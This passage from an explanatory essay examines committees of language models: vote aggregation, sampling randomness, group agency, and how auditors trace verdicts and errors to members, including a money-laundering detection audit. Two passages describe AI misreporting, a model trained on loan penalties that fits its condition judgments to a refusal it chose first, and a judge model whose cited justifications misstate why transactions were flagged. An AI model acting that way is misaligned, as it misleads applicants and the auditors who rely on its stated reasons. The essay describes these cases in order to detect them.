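If members can be inconsistent, a conflict that an auditor finds in the committee's judgments may come from the members themselves rather than from majority voting. Suppose M1 and M2 both accept identity, income and the debt condition, but refuse the loan anyway. Majority voting then gives the committee the same contradictory judgments. A conflict also no longer requires three premises. One is enough if every member accepts the only condition for the loan and still refuses it.

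This can easily happen if a developer puts each question to a model in a separate prompt. *Semantic Abstraction for Natural Language Inference* (2026) found that models reasoned differently about the same question when the prompt changed. A majority vote over the answers did about as well as the baseline, or worse.

An auditor should therefore check each member's judgment set against the lending policy before blaming the rule. A developer can also keep each member consistent by asking it only about the conditions and using software to work out what its answers imply for the loan. But then no model has given an opinion on the loan, and a model might answer differently if the auditor asked it directly.

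### A vote and a disposition to vote

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution, whereas a judge who decides that a contract exists will normally still think so later that day. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes a model that is asked to pick the best of three answers and replies A with probability 80% and B or C with probability 10% each. We need to distinguish such a model's disposition to vote, which is the set of probabilities, from its realised vote, which is the answer it gave on one occasion.

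The difference between how members tend to vote and how they vote in a given run matters even with a simple majority rule. Suppose three members each approve a certain loan in 80% of runs, independently. The committee approves it in about 90% of runs and refuses it in the rest, although the members themselves don't change. The votes cast in a run determine the verdict, but the members' tendencies determine only its probability. If an auditor runs the three members again, all three will repeat their original votes only 31% of the time, but the committee's verdict will repeat 81% of the time. A stable verdict is therefore poor evidence that the auditor has recovered the original votes, which only a log made at the time can show.

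Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering the models' temperature, which Kohli set to zero. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, left the temperature at the providers' default when asking 15 models for forecasts, so each forecast was one draw from a distribution. Small changes to the input can also change a vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a committee's majority verdict survives such changes if more than half of its members keep giving the same answer. Under a premise-based rule, the conclusion also survives if each premise has such a stable majority.

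An auditor who wants a member's real view on a single question can sample it many times and take its most frequent answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) explains that a vote over repeated samples of one model tends towards the model's most probable answer. This method can fail for linked questions, and List's calculations show how badly. He assumes that members vote independently and with the same probabilities, which is doubtful for a court but a good description of repeated samples of one model on one case.

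Two premises, P and Q, allow four consistent judgment sets: accept both, only P, only Q, or neither. The conclusion follows from both premises together. The table gives the probability that majorities accept each premise but reject the conclusion.

| Number of votes | All four sets equally likely | Both, only P, only Q: 33% each; neither: 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.4% | 21.6% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 61.9% |
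| 31 | 24.9% | 91.0% |
| 101 | about 25% | 99.9% |

In the last column, the model accepts each premise 66% of the time and the conclusion only 33% of the time. The answers within each sample are consistent, but the more samples the auditor takes, the more likely it is that the most frequent answers contradict one another. A single model can therefore have the discursive dilemma, and a committee of its copies will have the same problem.

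List also shows which cases are at risk. If both premises are true and each vote independently has between a 50% and about a 71% chance of getting each premise right, the probability of a conflict approaches 100% as the number of votes grows. Above 71%, it approaches zero, because most votes then get both premises right. With three premises, the boundary rises to about 79%. Drawing more samples from a model therefore helps in easy cases but can make a conflict nearly inevitable in harder ones.

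### Rules that vary from run to run

Some rules in use are not functions of the profile. In a mild case that Dietrich and List mention, a committee with an even number of members may have two middle estimates and pick one at random, which makes its rule non-deterministic.

A synthesiser that samples its words does something similar on every question. Given the same three outputs twice, it might approve a loan the first time and refuse it the second, so its verdict does not supervene on the votes, even set-wise. Turning off the randomness would not entirely solve this, because the synthesiser reads the whole reports, not only the votes in them. Two sets of reports can contain the same judgments on identity, income, debt and the loan but lead to different verdicts because one report is worded more forcefully or the order is different.

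To restore supervenience, we have to add to the base whatever else affects the verdict: the members' full texts and their order, the synthesiser's version and instructions, and its random draws. If we include the synthesiser's disposition but not its draws, the base fixes each verdict's probability but not which verdict the committee reaches.

A rule can be fixed even if it is hard to understand. Douven trained a small neural network to combine the 15 models' probability estimates into a single forecast. Nobody chose the network's formula, and Douven needed a separate search to find a readable approximation of it. But once trained, such a network can return the same forecast whenever it receives the same 15 numbers, so set-wise supervenience holds until someone retrains it. Even a simple, reproducible rule can depend on more than the votes. Kohli broke ties with a calculation that used the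 votes and the item's number in the dataset. Rerunning an item gives the same result, but two items with identical tied votes may get different verdicts.

One could also count the synthesiser as a member. The rule would then be a dictatorship, because the committee's answer is always the synthesiser's, and even proposition-wise supervenience would hold. Both would be true even if the synthesiser ignored everything the other members wrote, so an auditor could not use them to determine whether those members' judgments made any difference.

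## Whether the committee has a position of its own

After the loan committee approves an application that all three members would have refused, the lender might note in its files that the committee thinks the applicant should get the loan. It is not obvious that anyone thinks so. We also attribute views to courts, electorates and financial markets, and we can mean quite different things by this. An auditor should be able to find the committee's view among its members' views if it is just shorthand for them, but otherwise needs to know what kind of thing to look for.

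### Summaries, shared views and corporate views

List's *Three kinds of collective attitudes* (2014) distinguishes three things people may mean when they say that a group believes something.

People who say that a committee holds a view may mean an aggregate attitude, a summary of the members' attitudes under some voting rule or statistic. When we say that today's teenagers like Facebook, we summarise what many teenagers like. The teenagers don't have to know each other or do anything together, and the summary may be useful only to the person who made it. We also have no reason to expect such summaries to be consistent, because the people in an opinion poll are not a single agent.

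A group has a common attitude when every member holds it, believes that the others hold it, believes that the others believe everyone holds it, and so on. Common attitudes help people coordinate. For example, a banknote keeps its value because people believe it is valuable and expect others to believe so too. If each member is consistent, the group's common attitudes are also consistent, because every member holds all of them.

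A corporate attitude belongs to a group that is an agent in its own right, and it guides what the group does. The members need not share it. For example, a state can act on information from its intelligence services that most of its citizens have never thought about.

All three members of the loan committee refuse the loan, so the committee's approval can't be a summary of their views on it or a common attitude. But it doesn't follow that the approval is a corporate attitude. List suggests that the results of premise-based rules may just be summaries adjusted to make them coherent, or they may be views that the group could rationally adopt if it were an agent. He therefore says that such rules produce "potential corporate attitudes". To find out whether a committee really has corporate attitudes, we have to look at more than how it counts votes.

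Under the conclusion-based rule, the committee's refusal is an ordinary summary of its members' conclusions, but it is not a common attitude, because models that answer separately have no beliefs about one another's answers. Models that discuss a case can come closer to having one. In the study by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues, groups agreed on a score for each conference paper after a discussion in which members could read each other's views.

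### Believing something and asserting it

Some philosophers, including Margaret Gilbert, think that a group can believe something its members don't personally believe. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* classes Gilbert's account as non-summative, meaning that it doesn't treat a group's belief as a summary of its members' beliefs. For Gilbert, a group believes something when its members jointly commit to believing it as a body. Each member must then speak and act accordingly when representing the group. If a member contradicts the group's view without adding something like "personally, I think", the others have a right to object. No member can cancel the commitment alone.

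Judges can make such a commitment to a ruling they voted against, but three models that each receive a loan application in a separate prompt can't, because none of them has any information that a committee exists. So on Gilbert's account, the loan committee has no beliefs. List thinks that collective subjects of Gilbert's kind have attitudes similar to corporate ones, but he doubts that we need to assume such a subject whenever people do something together.

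The philosopher Jennifer Lackey separates what a group believes from what it asserts. On her account, a group can assert something through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it, even if no member believes it. For the group to believe something, a significant share of the members whose views count must believe it, and their grounds for believing it must be coherent as a set. A group can therefore assert something it does not believe, which makes it possible for groups to lie.

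This distinction applies to the loan committee. None of its members accepts that the lender should approve the loan, so on Lackey's account the committee doesn't believe it either. But the applicant still receives an approval letter, which is an assertion. The assertion is probably the lender's and not the committee's, since the lender decided to send out the committee's output under its own name. So the approval can be a stated position, with the usual consequences for the applicant, even though neither the members nor the committee believes the loan should be approved.

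### The case for group agents

List and Pettit defend the stronger view that some groups are agents. They rely on a definition of agency that does not mention brains or consciousness. List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives three conditions. An agent has:

- representational states, which encode how it takes things to be (its "beliefs");
- motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be (its "desires" or "goals");
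- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

Combined with the impossibility theorems, this definition leads to an argument that we can set out in four premises:

1. A system is an agent only if we can make sense of its behaviour as the pursuit of goals in the light of beliefs, which requires its attitudes to be at least roughly consistent.
2. A group that judges connected questions cannot, in general, be reliably consistent and complete in its judgments if it takes its view on each question from its members' views on that question.
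3. We cannot explain the behaviour of some groups, such as firms and states, without treating them as agents.
4. If we have to ascribe a property to something in order to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think that it really has that property.

The conclusion is that some groups probably are agents, and that their attitudes don't simply reproduce their members' attitudes question by question.

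The consistency requirement is not meant to be strict. People make many errors of reasoning and are still agents, and List allows groups similar lapses. But we go on treating a confused person as an agent because we already know that human beings in general are agents. For a group, List puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that it is one. Nobody needs to suppose that a stampede has beliefs and goals, for example, because the reactions of the individuals in it explain it better.

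The claim about firms and states is partly empirical. Economists model firms as maximising profit, and some international relations theorists modelled the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. List does not think that cooperation is enough to make a group an agent. When workers go on strike together, we can still explain the strike by what each worker does, even if they all share an intention.

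We believe in gravity because physicists can't explain certain phenomena without it. The last premise applies the same reasoning to groups. This gives us only a provisional reason to believe in a group agent, since a better theory might not need one.

### Why an unexpected verdict is not evidence of an agent

The theorems don't show that the loan committee is a group agent, even if group agents must have views that don't follow from their members' views on the same question and the committee has such a view. Inferring that it is one would be like concluding that an animal is a dog because it has four legs.

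A committee that decided every application by tossing a coin would also violate proposition-wise supervenience, because the same votes on the loan could lead to either verdict, but nobody would call it an agent. Requiring the committee's judgments to be consistent doesn't help either. *SLMJury* formed ten panels by recombining verdicts that five models had already given. A researcher with stored judgments on loan applications could do the same, apply a premise-based rule in a spreadsheet, and find consistent verdicts that every member of a panel had opposed, even though each panel was only a selection of rows in a file.

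Conversely, a group that always adopts its leader's judgments satisfies proposition-wise supervenience, yet it may pursue goals in a changing world quite effectively. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, notes that we might describe the leader of such a group as a single powerful agent whom the others help. Someone is acting whether we count the group or the leader as the agent, so the supervenience test can't be a test for agency.

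### Can the members' attitudes account for the group's view?

In *How to Be a Redundant Realist*, Sylvan accepts that a group may believe things that few of its members believe, but denies that this makes the group's belief irreducible. It may still depend on a weaker attitude that the members take to the same proposition. In the contract case, Judge Y does not believe that the defendant is liable. But once the court has voted issue by issue, Judge Y may accept liability for the court's purposes, sign the order and help to enforce it. If the court's view consists in enough judges accepting liability in this way, it reduces to the members' attitudes, though not to their beliefs.

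A defender of group agents can reply that the judges accept liability because the court's procedure produced that result, not the other way around. Their acceptance may help keep the ruling in force, but it doesn't explain why the court reached that ruling rather than another.

The reply is even more convincing for many committees of models. M1, M2 and M3 each send their judgments to the software and never receive the committee's decision. The committee has approved the loan, but none of its members accepts the approval for any purpose, so there is no acceptance among them to which Sylvan could reduce it. The developer and the lender's staff do accept the approval, but they are not members.

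Sylvan also argues that it is either false or uncontroversial to claim that nobody can predict a group's attitudes from facts about its members. For the loan committee, the members' complete judgments and the rule are enough to predict the verdict. Their votes on the loan alone are not enough, but critics of group agents can accept this.

Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, accepts most of List and Pettit's reasoning but draws a different conclusion. The theorems show that a group's intentions can't always be fully rational if a rule derives them from the members' attitudes. List and Pettit infer that some group intentions don't come from such a rule. Flanagan thinks we should instead give up the assumption that a group's intentions are always fully rational.

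We can learn what a prime minister intends without studying the prime minister's brain, because the prime minister can tell a spokesperson, who tells us. A group can't tell its spokesperson anything, because it has no voice of its own. According to Flanagan, we therefore have to work out the group's intention from its members' attitudes, and for that we need to know the rule. Any group intention we can identify must then come from a rule.

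Courts provide some support for this. In 1949, in *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.*, the US Supreme Court upheld a law by five votes to four, although a majority of the justices rejected each of the two legal grounds offered for it. Lawyers had no difficulty saying what the court had decided, because they counted the votes on the outcome and didn't need the court's reasons to be coherent. Flanagan concludes that we hold groups to a lower standard of rationality than individuals. We would object if a group preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, but we ascribe a decision to a court even when its reasons don't support it.

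Pettit instead holds that when a group's members authorise someone to speak for it, the spokesperson's statements create the group's attitudes rather than report existing ones, so the spokesperson cannot get them wrong. If this is right, we can learn what a group thinks just by listening to its spokesperson. Flanagan could answer that "the group thinks whatever its spokesperson says" is also a rule.

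For the loan committee, this disagreement is largely about the word "reducible", because both sides correctly describe the same calculation. Flanagan would call the approval reducible because a rule derives it from the members' judgments, while List and Pettit would call it irreducible because the members' votes on the loan don't determine it by themselves.

A committee that follows a premise-based rule may also fall short of Flanagan's standard of rationality. The rule guarantees consistency mechanically, whereas Flanagan thinks a rational agent resolves a conflict by reflecting on which of its attitudes to give up. List and Pettit describe a straw-vote procedure that comes closer to this. The members vote on one question at a time and check each result against the earlier ones. If there is a conflict, they discuss which result to drop. The loan committee would accept identity, income and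 the debt condition, notice that its refusal of the loan contradicts them, and have to revise at least one of the four judgments. It might approve the loan or reconsider the applicant's debts.

Even when a group deliberates, facts about its individual members may be enough to explain its behaviour. *Accounting for groups* examined how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments. The board violated each of List and Pettit's conditions on aggregation, but in ways the study could explain by looking at individuals. This shows that we should examine how a particular group reached its view before we attribute that view to a group agent, though it doesn't refute the general case for group agents.

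### Members that vote for the outcome they want

The theorems take the members' judgments as given. Real voters may misreport theirs, and the philosopher Lars Moen thinks that this undermines the case for group agents. (*Groups as fictional agents* (2023), another of Moen's papers, asks whether group agency is just a fiction.)

In Moen's example, a committee will give a lecturer tenure only if the lecturer is good at both research and teaching. A thinks the lecturer is good at both, B only at research, and C only at teaching. Under a premise-based rule, honest votes lead to tenure. But if B and C care mainly about the outcome, B can vote against the research and C against the teaching, and the committee will deny tenure, as it would under a conclusion-based rule. If B and C mainly want their views on research and teaching to prevail, the committee grants tenure under either rule. The outcome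 therefore depends on what the members want, not on the group's procedure, so Moen sees no need for a group agent to explain it.

In the loan example, one dishonest vote would be enough. Suppose M1 wants to prevent the loan and knows how the others will vote. It can vote against the identity condition even though it believes the condition is met. The condition then fails by two votes to one, and the committee refuses the loan, as every member wanted. But the committee also gives the applicant a false reason for the refusal, since two of the three members think the applicant's identity is genuine.

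Pettit says that the members remain ultimately in charge of a group agent, and he does not regard their power as a problem. In his view, the group's autonomy only means that its views don't follow theirs issue by issue. Moen's point is harder to dismiss if the members' wishes make the procedure irrelevant.

The objection is much weaker against a committee of models with no stake in the verdict. To vote strategically, a member must prefer one outcome, know the rule and have some idea of how the others will vote. A model that receives only the question "Does this applicant's income suffice?" may meet none of these conditions. List and Pettit hoped human groups could encourage honesty through social approval, but Moen doubts this would work. A developer can instead withhold the information a strategic voter would need.

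Moen also concedes that if members cared only about voting honestly on each question, the group's procedure would determine its attitudes, and we would have to treat the group as an agent to understand it. This objection may therefore be weaker against committees of models than against the human groups for which List and Pettit developed their theory. Still, honest members are not enough to make a group an agent, since the judgments stored in the researcher's spreadsheet could all be honest without making it one.

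A model may also have a stake in the outcome. A developer might train a member with a penalty for each loan that goes bad, and the member could learn to find fault with conditions that an applicant actually meets. A model that judges the conditions and the loan in one answer might decide to refuse the loan first and then fit its judgments of the conditions to that decision. This has the same effect as B's dishonest vote, but requires no strategy or knowledge of the other members. One way to detect it is to ask the model about an applicant's income with and without mentioning the loan, and compare the answers.

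### Three committees

Whether a committee of models is an agent depends on what the whole system does. The table applies List's three conditions to three possible designs.

| | Representations | Goals | Capacity to act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off vote | A single verdict | None | None |
| Standing panel with a memory | A record that it checks and updates | At most, keeping its record consistent | Only on its own record |
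| Panel that acts on its verdicts | A record of applicants and results | A target that it pursues in different circumstances | Yes |

In the one-off vote, three models judge one loan application and the software returns a verdict. Pettit contrasts an agent with a group of strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. The strangers act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would do if the child were on a crumbling cliff instead. The loan software is more predictable, since it would return a verdict on any application. But it pursues no goal by doing so, and the lender decides what happens next.

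A standing panel might store its verdicts, treat them as precedents and use the straw-vote procedure when a new verdict conflicts with an old one. It would then have a settled way of updating its attitudes that survives changes in its membership, which Pettit thinks an agent needs. If the developer replaced M2, the panel would still be bound by its earlier rulings. Even with this memory, a panel that only answers questions would be less like an agent than a firm is, because it does nothing outside its own files and it is hard to say what it wants apart from consistency.

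Suppose the lender lets a panel run its small-loans business and tells it to keep defaults below 2%. When defaults rise, the panel asks applicants for more documents, lends smaller sums and reviews loans it approved earlier. We can predict much of this by assuming that the panel wants to keep defaults low and believes that some applicants are hiding debts. The panel meets List's three conditions even though the lender chose its goal, since agents can have goals that someone designed into them.

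Acting on its verdicts does not always make a committee an agent. The banking system in *HARP* rejects a transfer if any of its agents recommends a block. List is willing to count even a thermostat as a trivial agent, and by that standard the banking system might qualify too. Pettit is stricter, and denies that a sunflower turning towards the sun is an agent, because it copes with only one kind of change. The banking system seems closer to the sunflower, because it can only approve or reject transfers and applies the same fixed test every time.

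Even in the lending business, the panel might not be the agent. If one model plans the strategy and the others only vote on applications, we may be able to explain everything by treating the planner as the agent and the others as its tools. The case for the panel is stronger if no single member plans its strategy and the same pattern continues when the developer replaces any one of them. But a developer who has the rule and a complete log may be able to explain the panel's behaviour without ascribing beliefs or goals to it. The claim that we need a group agent to explain the behaviour is therefore harder to defend for a simple panel than for a large firm, whose inner workings nobody can record so completely.

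Pettit adds a condition that most committees of models would fail. He thinks that the members of a human group agent must intentionally go along with the group, at least in the sense of foreseeing that they contribute to what it does. He contrasts this with a beehive, which acts like a single agent although the bees follow more or less mechanical programs. If models don't know that they belong to a committee, the lending panel resembles the beehive more than the firm. It could still be an agent, but not the kind that Pettit attributes to human groups.

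### The auditor's problem without a group agent

The puzzle in the loan example does not depend on whether the committee is an agent. Three clerks who had never met could record the same judgments on paper forms, and a spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule. An auditor who questioned the clerks would face the same puzzle, even though nobody would think the clerks and the spreadsheet together had a mind of their own.

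## Tracing a verdict or an error to a member

None of the three clerks thinks the lender should approve the loan, yet the spreadsheet approved it because of what they wrote on their forms. An auditor who asks which member is behind a verdict may therefore want to know which member holds the committee's view, or which member's output led the committee to adopt it. Here, no clerk holds the view, but the committee would not have reached it without all three clerks' forms.

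### Holding a verdict and causing it

A but-for cause is a factor without which the outcome would have been different, everything else held fixed. Under the premise-based rule, the loan committee accepted the identity, income and debt conditions, each by 2 to 1. M1 voted yes on identity. If it had voted no, that condition would have failed by 2 to 1 and the committee would have refused the loan. The same holds for the other five yes votes. Each member cast two of the six, so each member is a but-for cause of an approval that it opposed.

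The members' other votes made no difference. If M1 had accepted the debt condition, the condition would have passed 3 to 0 instead of 2 to 1. Changing a member's vote on the loan itself would also have had no effect, because the premise-based rule ignores those votes.

Under the conclusion-based rule, by contrast, all three members refuse the loan, and so does the committee. But if any one of them had voted for it, the committee would still have refused by 2 to 1.

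| Rule | Verdict | Members that hold the verdict | Members that are but-for causes of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | Approves | None | All three |
| Conclusion-based | Refuses | All three | None |

With an explicit rule and a log of the votes, an auditor can work all this out without running a model again. A synthesiser makes it harder, because the auditor has to alter one member's report, run the synthesiser again and see whether its answer changes. The answer may change anyway, because the synthesiser samples its words. Suppose it approves a loan in 70 of 100 runs with M1's report and in 40 of 100 without it. M1's report clearly made approval more likely, but we can't tell whether this applicant would have got the loan without that report.

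### Degrees of responsibility

It seems odd that nobody caused a unanimous refusal. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, avoid this conclusion by also considering what would have happened if other votes had been different. If M2 had voted for the loan, the committee would have refused it by 2 to 1, and M1's vote would have been decisive. On their account, this makes M1's vote a cause of the actual refusal, though a weaker one than a decisive vote.

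They measure a vote's strength as a cause by its degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that vote decisive. A vote that is not a cause has degree 0.

- In a vote of 2 to 1, both votes on the winning side are already decisive, so k = 0 and each has degree 1. The losing vote has degree 0.
- In a vote of 3 to 0, one other vote would have to change, so k = 1 and each vote has degree 1/2.
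- In a vote of 11 to 0, five others would have to change, so each vote has degree 1/6.

Each member of the loan committee therefore has degree 1 for the approval that they all opposed, but only 1/2 for the refusal that they all supported under the conclusion-based rule. Under the veto rule, each member's degree for the refusal falls to 1/3, because one refusal is enough to block the loan and both other members would have to switch to supporting the loan before the third member's vote became decisive.

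These degrees add up to 2 in a vote of 2 to 1 and to 1.5 in a vote of 3 to 0, so they are not shares of a whole. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they don't behave like probabilities either. They also leave out intentions and the alternatives open to whoever acted, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer them as a measure of moral responsibility.

A member's degree may be uncertain if the log has gaps. Suppose the log shows that the committee accepted identity and that M1 voted for it, but the other two votes are missing. At least one of them must have been a "yes". M1's degree is 1 if only one was a "yes" and 1/2 if both were, and the auditor should report both values.

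The order in which software reads the votes can also affect which vote counts as the cause of a verdict. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Her throw is not a but-for cause, since the bottle would have broken anyway, but we still want to say that Suzy broke it and Billy did not. Chockler and Halpern's definition gives this result if the description of the case includes which rock hit the bottle. Similarly, software that applies a veto rule might stop at the first refusal it reads. If that refusal is M1's, M1's vote caused the committee's refusal and M2's did not, although M2's would have had the same effect.

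### Dividing the credit

An auditor who wants shares that add up can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation among the players of a game. We imagine adding the members to the committee one at a time, note how much each changes the outcome when it joins, and average over all the orders in which they could join. As a formula, member i's credit is

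φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every group S of members that leaves out i, n is the number of members, and v(S) is the outcome when only the members in S cast their actual votes. For the loan committee, v is 1 if the committee approves the loan and 0 if it refuses.

To calculate v, we have to decide how to count the votes of members outside S. Suppose an absent member counts as voting "no" on everything. M1 and M2 can't get the loan approved by themselves, because they both accept identity but only one accepts income and only one accepts the debt condition. The other two pairs fail in the same way. The committee therefore approves only when the last member joins. Each member comes last in two of the six orders, so each gets a credit of one third.

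Now suppose an absent member counts as voting "yes" on everything. The committee then approves the loan even if all its members are absent. Only one member votes against each condition, so adding the real members doesn't change the verdict, and every member's credit is zero.

A lender might instead use M1 as its standard model and fill any empty seat with another copy of it. Replacing M1 with a copy of itself has no effect, so M1 gets no credit. Replacing M2 or M3 with a copy of M1 adds a second vote against the debt condition and blocks the loan. Because the approval requires both M2 and M3, each gets half the credit.

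| What replaces an absent member | Credit of M1 | Credit of M2 | Credit of M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vote against every condition | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A vote for every condition | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another copy of M1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The votes, the rule and the verdict are the same in every row. The credits differ because each row compares the actual committee with a different alternative. A lender considering replacing M2 will care about a different comparison from a lender considering abolishing the committee. Saying "M2 was half responsible for this approval" therefore means little unless the auditor says what would have taken M2's place.

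### Who flagged the transaction?

*Who Makes the Decision?* (Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) applied both measures to an experimental system that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. Its components have different jobs and don't vote on the same questions, but a fixed procedure combines their outputs into one verdict. The system processes each transaction as follows.

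1. Two detectors give risk scores to the transaction and to the digital wallets linked to it.
2. One language model gathers evidence, and another retrieves clauses from regulatory documents.
3. A third model, the judge, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's risk score. It decides whether to flag the transaction and writes a justification that cites the clauses.
4. A gate, also a language model, cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it.
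5. A fixed rule, the wallet override, flags the transaction if any linked wallet has a risk score of at least 0.90, whatever the judge decided.

The auditors specified in advance what happens when a component is switched off. Without the judge, there is no verdict to flag a transaction; without the gate, every flag from the judge goes through; and without the override, the wallet scores never trigger a flag. The auditors then held the evidence fixed for 120 transactions and calculated how often the system would flag each one under every combination of the three components. Because the judge's answers vary, they sampled the judge five times per transaction and defined v as the probability of a flag.

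Of the 120 transactions, 80 were lawful and chosen for comparison. The other 40 were hard cases involving wallets labelled illicit, although only eight of those transactions were themselves illicit. The table gives the average Shapley credit for a flag.

| | Override | Judge | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 120 transactions | +0.554 | +0.119 | −0.087 |
| 80 lawful transactions | +0.444 | +0.179 | −0.130 |
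| 40 hard cases | +0.775 | 0 | 0 |

On average, the system flagged a transaction with probability 0.587, and the override's credit was about 94% of that. The judge never flagged a hard case and received credit only on lawful transactions, where every flag is a false alarm. The gate's credit was negative because it cancelled most of those false alarms.

The but-for test on individual cases gave a similar result. The system had flagged 70 of 160 stored cases from earlier runs. The override was a but-for cause of all 70 flags, while the judge was a but-for cause of at most six.

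The judge wrote the justifications and cited the regulations in them, even though a rule that compares one number with 0.90 had produced most of the flags. An analyst reading a justification would naturally take it as the reason the system flagged the transaction. The citations could also be irrelevant. When the auditors gave the judge clauses that did not apply to a case, it often quoted one of them verbatim as the basis for a flag, and the system's citation check passed the quotation because the words were in the document.

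The judge's own verdict also depended heavily on the risk score. With the evidence unchanged, it flagged none of the 120 transactions when the auditors set the displayed score to 0.1 or 0.3, and all of them when they set it to 0.7 or 0.9. But the share flagged by the whole system changed by less than four percentage points, because the gate rejected nearly all the judge's flags and the override settled most of the rest. Testing the judge alone would have revealed a serious fault that had little effect on the system's flags.

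A setting nearly misled the auditors about the judge. In the first runs, they had not set how much text the judge could read, so the server cut off its instructions. The judge never flagged a hard case, so the override automatically got all the credit for flagging them. When the auditors repeated the test with a deliberately short limit, the judge gave no verdict in 70% of cases, its credit was indistinguishable from zero, and the gate's credit changed from negative to positive. An auditor who finds that a member has no influence should therefore check that it is working before concluding that the design makes it irrelevant.

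The two measures can also differ. Chaughule and colleagues tried a version of the override that could clear a transaction as well as flag it. In eight comparisons the gate had already cancelled every flag from the judge, so the new clearing rule had no flags left to clear, and its degree of responsibility was zero. Its Shapley credit was −1/6, because the Shapley value also counts combinations in which the gate is off and the clearing rule cancels the flags instead. An auditor investigating one complaint needs the degree of responsibility, which describes what happened in that case. A developer deciding whether to keep the rule as a backup may care more about the Shapley credit.

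None of this shows that the override was accurate. On a separate set of transactions that the main detector had cleared, the system flagged 12 of 26 illicit ones and 18 of 48 lawful ones, and every flag came from the override. The developer can use the audit to identify which component to fix.

The study examined only one system in depth, using data with few illicit transactions, but smaller tests on two published systems found the same division of labour. In the first, a detector selects suspicious computer activity and a language model writes a report on the attack. The auditors gave the model all 26 candidates, including 18 harmless ones, and it reported an attack every time, so the detector's selection determined the verdict. In the second, a language model grades how suspicious a cryptocurrency address is, but the code gives every grade the same final label. Running the same inputs again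 changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses but almost never changed the label. Both tests used a small Llama model in place of the systems' original models.

### Finding the step that went wrong

A member can cause an outcome without making a mistake, so to find mistakes, an auditor has to compare what the members did with what they should have done. Researchers have tried to automate this comparison with language models.

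*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems in which several models work together. The paper defines a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to the correction. Three experts marked the agent responsible for this error and the step where it occurred in each log, which took them a total of about 84 hours. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own annotations.

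The best method for finding the right agent succeeded in 53.5% of cases. A different method was best for finding the right step, and it succeeded in 14.2%. Showing a model the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent than showing it one step at a time, but worse for finding the step.

Results have improved a good deal since then. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that looks at how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu. The next agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and that becomes the final answer. Tracing where the final answer came from would lead back to the program, but the error happened when the agent read the program's output.

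Guo and colleagues tested the method on 1,228 failed runs from five sets of logs. Averaged over the five sets, it named the right agent in 66.8% of cases and the right step in 57.6%. We can't compare these averages directly with the 2025 figures, because only two of the five sets come from Who&When. In the other three, the researchers who built the test had planted the errors.

| Method | Test set | Right agent | Right step |
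|---|---|---|---|
| Best methods of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| BLADE | Who&When, hand-built system | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| BLADE | Who&When, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| BLADE | Three sets with planted errors | 59.2% to 84.0% | 56.6% to 80.9% |
| BLADE | Average of all five sets | 66.8% | 57.6% |

Other results on Who&When confirm that much of the progress is real. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted newer models to find the error. Claude Opus 5 found the right step in 50.8% of logs from the generated systems and 35.7% from the hand-built one, compared with GPT-4o's best figures in 2025 of 16.6% and 8.8% without access to the correct answer. Better methods also help. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai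 and colleagues (2026) reached 50.0% and 32.8% with GPT-4o by tracing how errors spread from step to step.

Most of these systems work in sequence, with each agent building on what others have done. The members of the loan committee answer separately, so there are no handoffs to examine. A member's error is easier to find in one respect, because the auditor can compare each vote with the facts. Deciding what to do when this comparison turns up several errors, or none, is harder.

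### More than one decisive error

When a log contains several decisive errors, Zhang and colleagues count the earliest as the cause of the failure, and both Guo and colleagues and Liao and colleagues follow them. This rule makes scoring simple because it gives every log one right answer, but we can test it on the loan example.

Suppose again that the applicant is hiding a debt but meets the other two conditions, so M2 and M3 outvote M1 on the debt condition and the committee approves a bad loan. If M2 had rejected that condition, the condition would have failed by 2 to 1 and the lender would have refused the loan. The same is true of M3, so each of them made a decisive error.

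Under the benchmark's rule, the culprit is whichever of M2 and M3 answered first. But neither member saw the other's answer, so the order didn't affect what they did. If the developer sends all three prompts at the same moment, the culprit may be whichever model ran on the faster server. A developer who retrained only that member would leave an identical error in the other.

M2 also wrongly rejected the income condition and M3 wrongly rejected identity, but correcting these errors would not have changed the verdict. M1 made no errors and spotted the debt, but it is still a but-for cause of the bad loan, because its correct votes for identity and income were both necessary for the approval. An auditor who looked only for causes would therefore list all three members.

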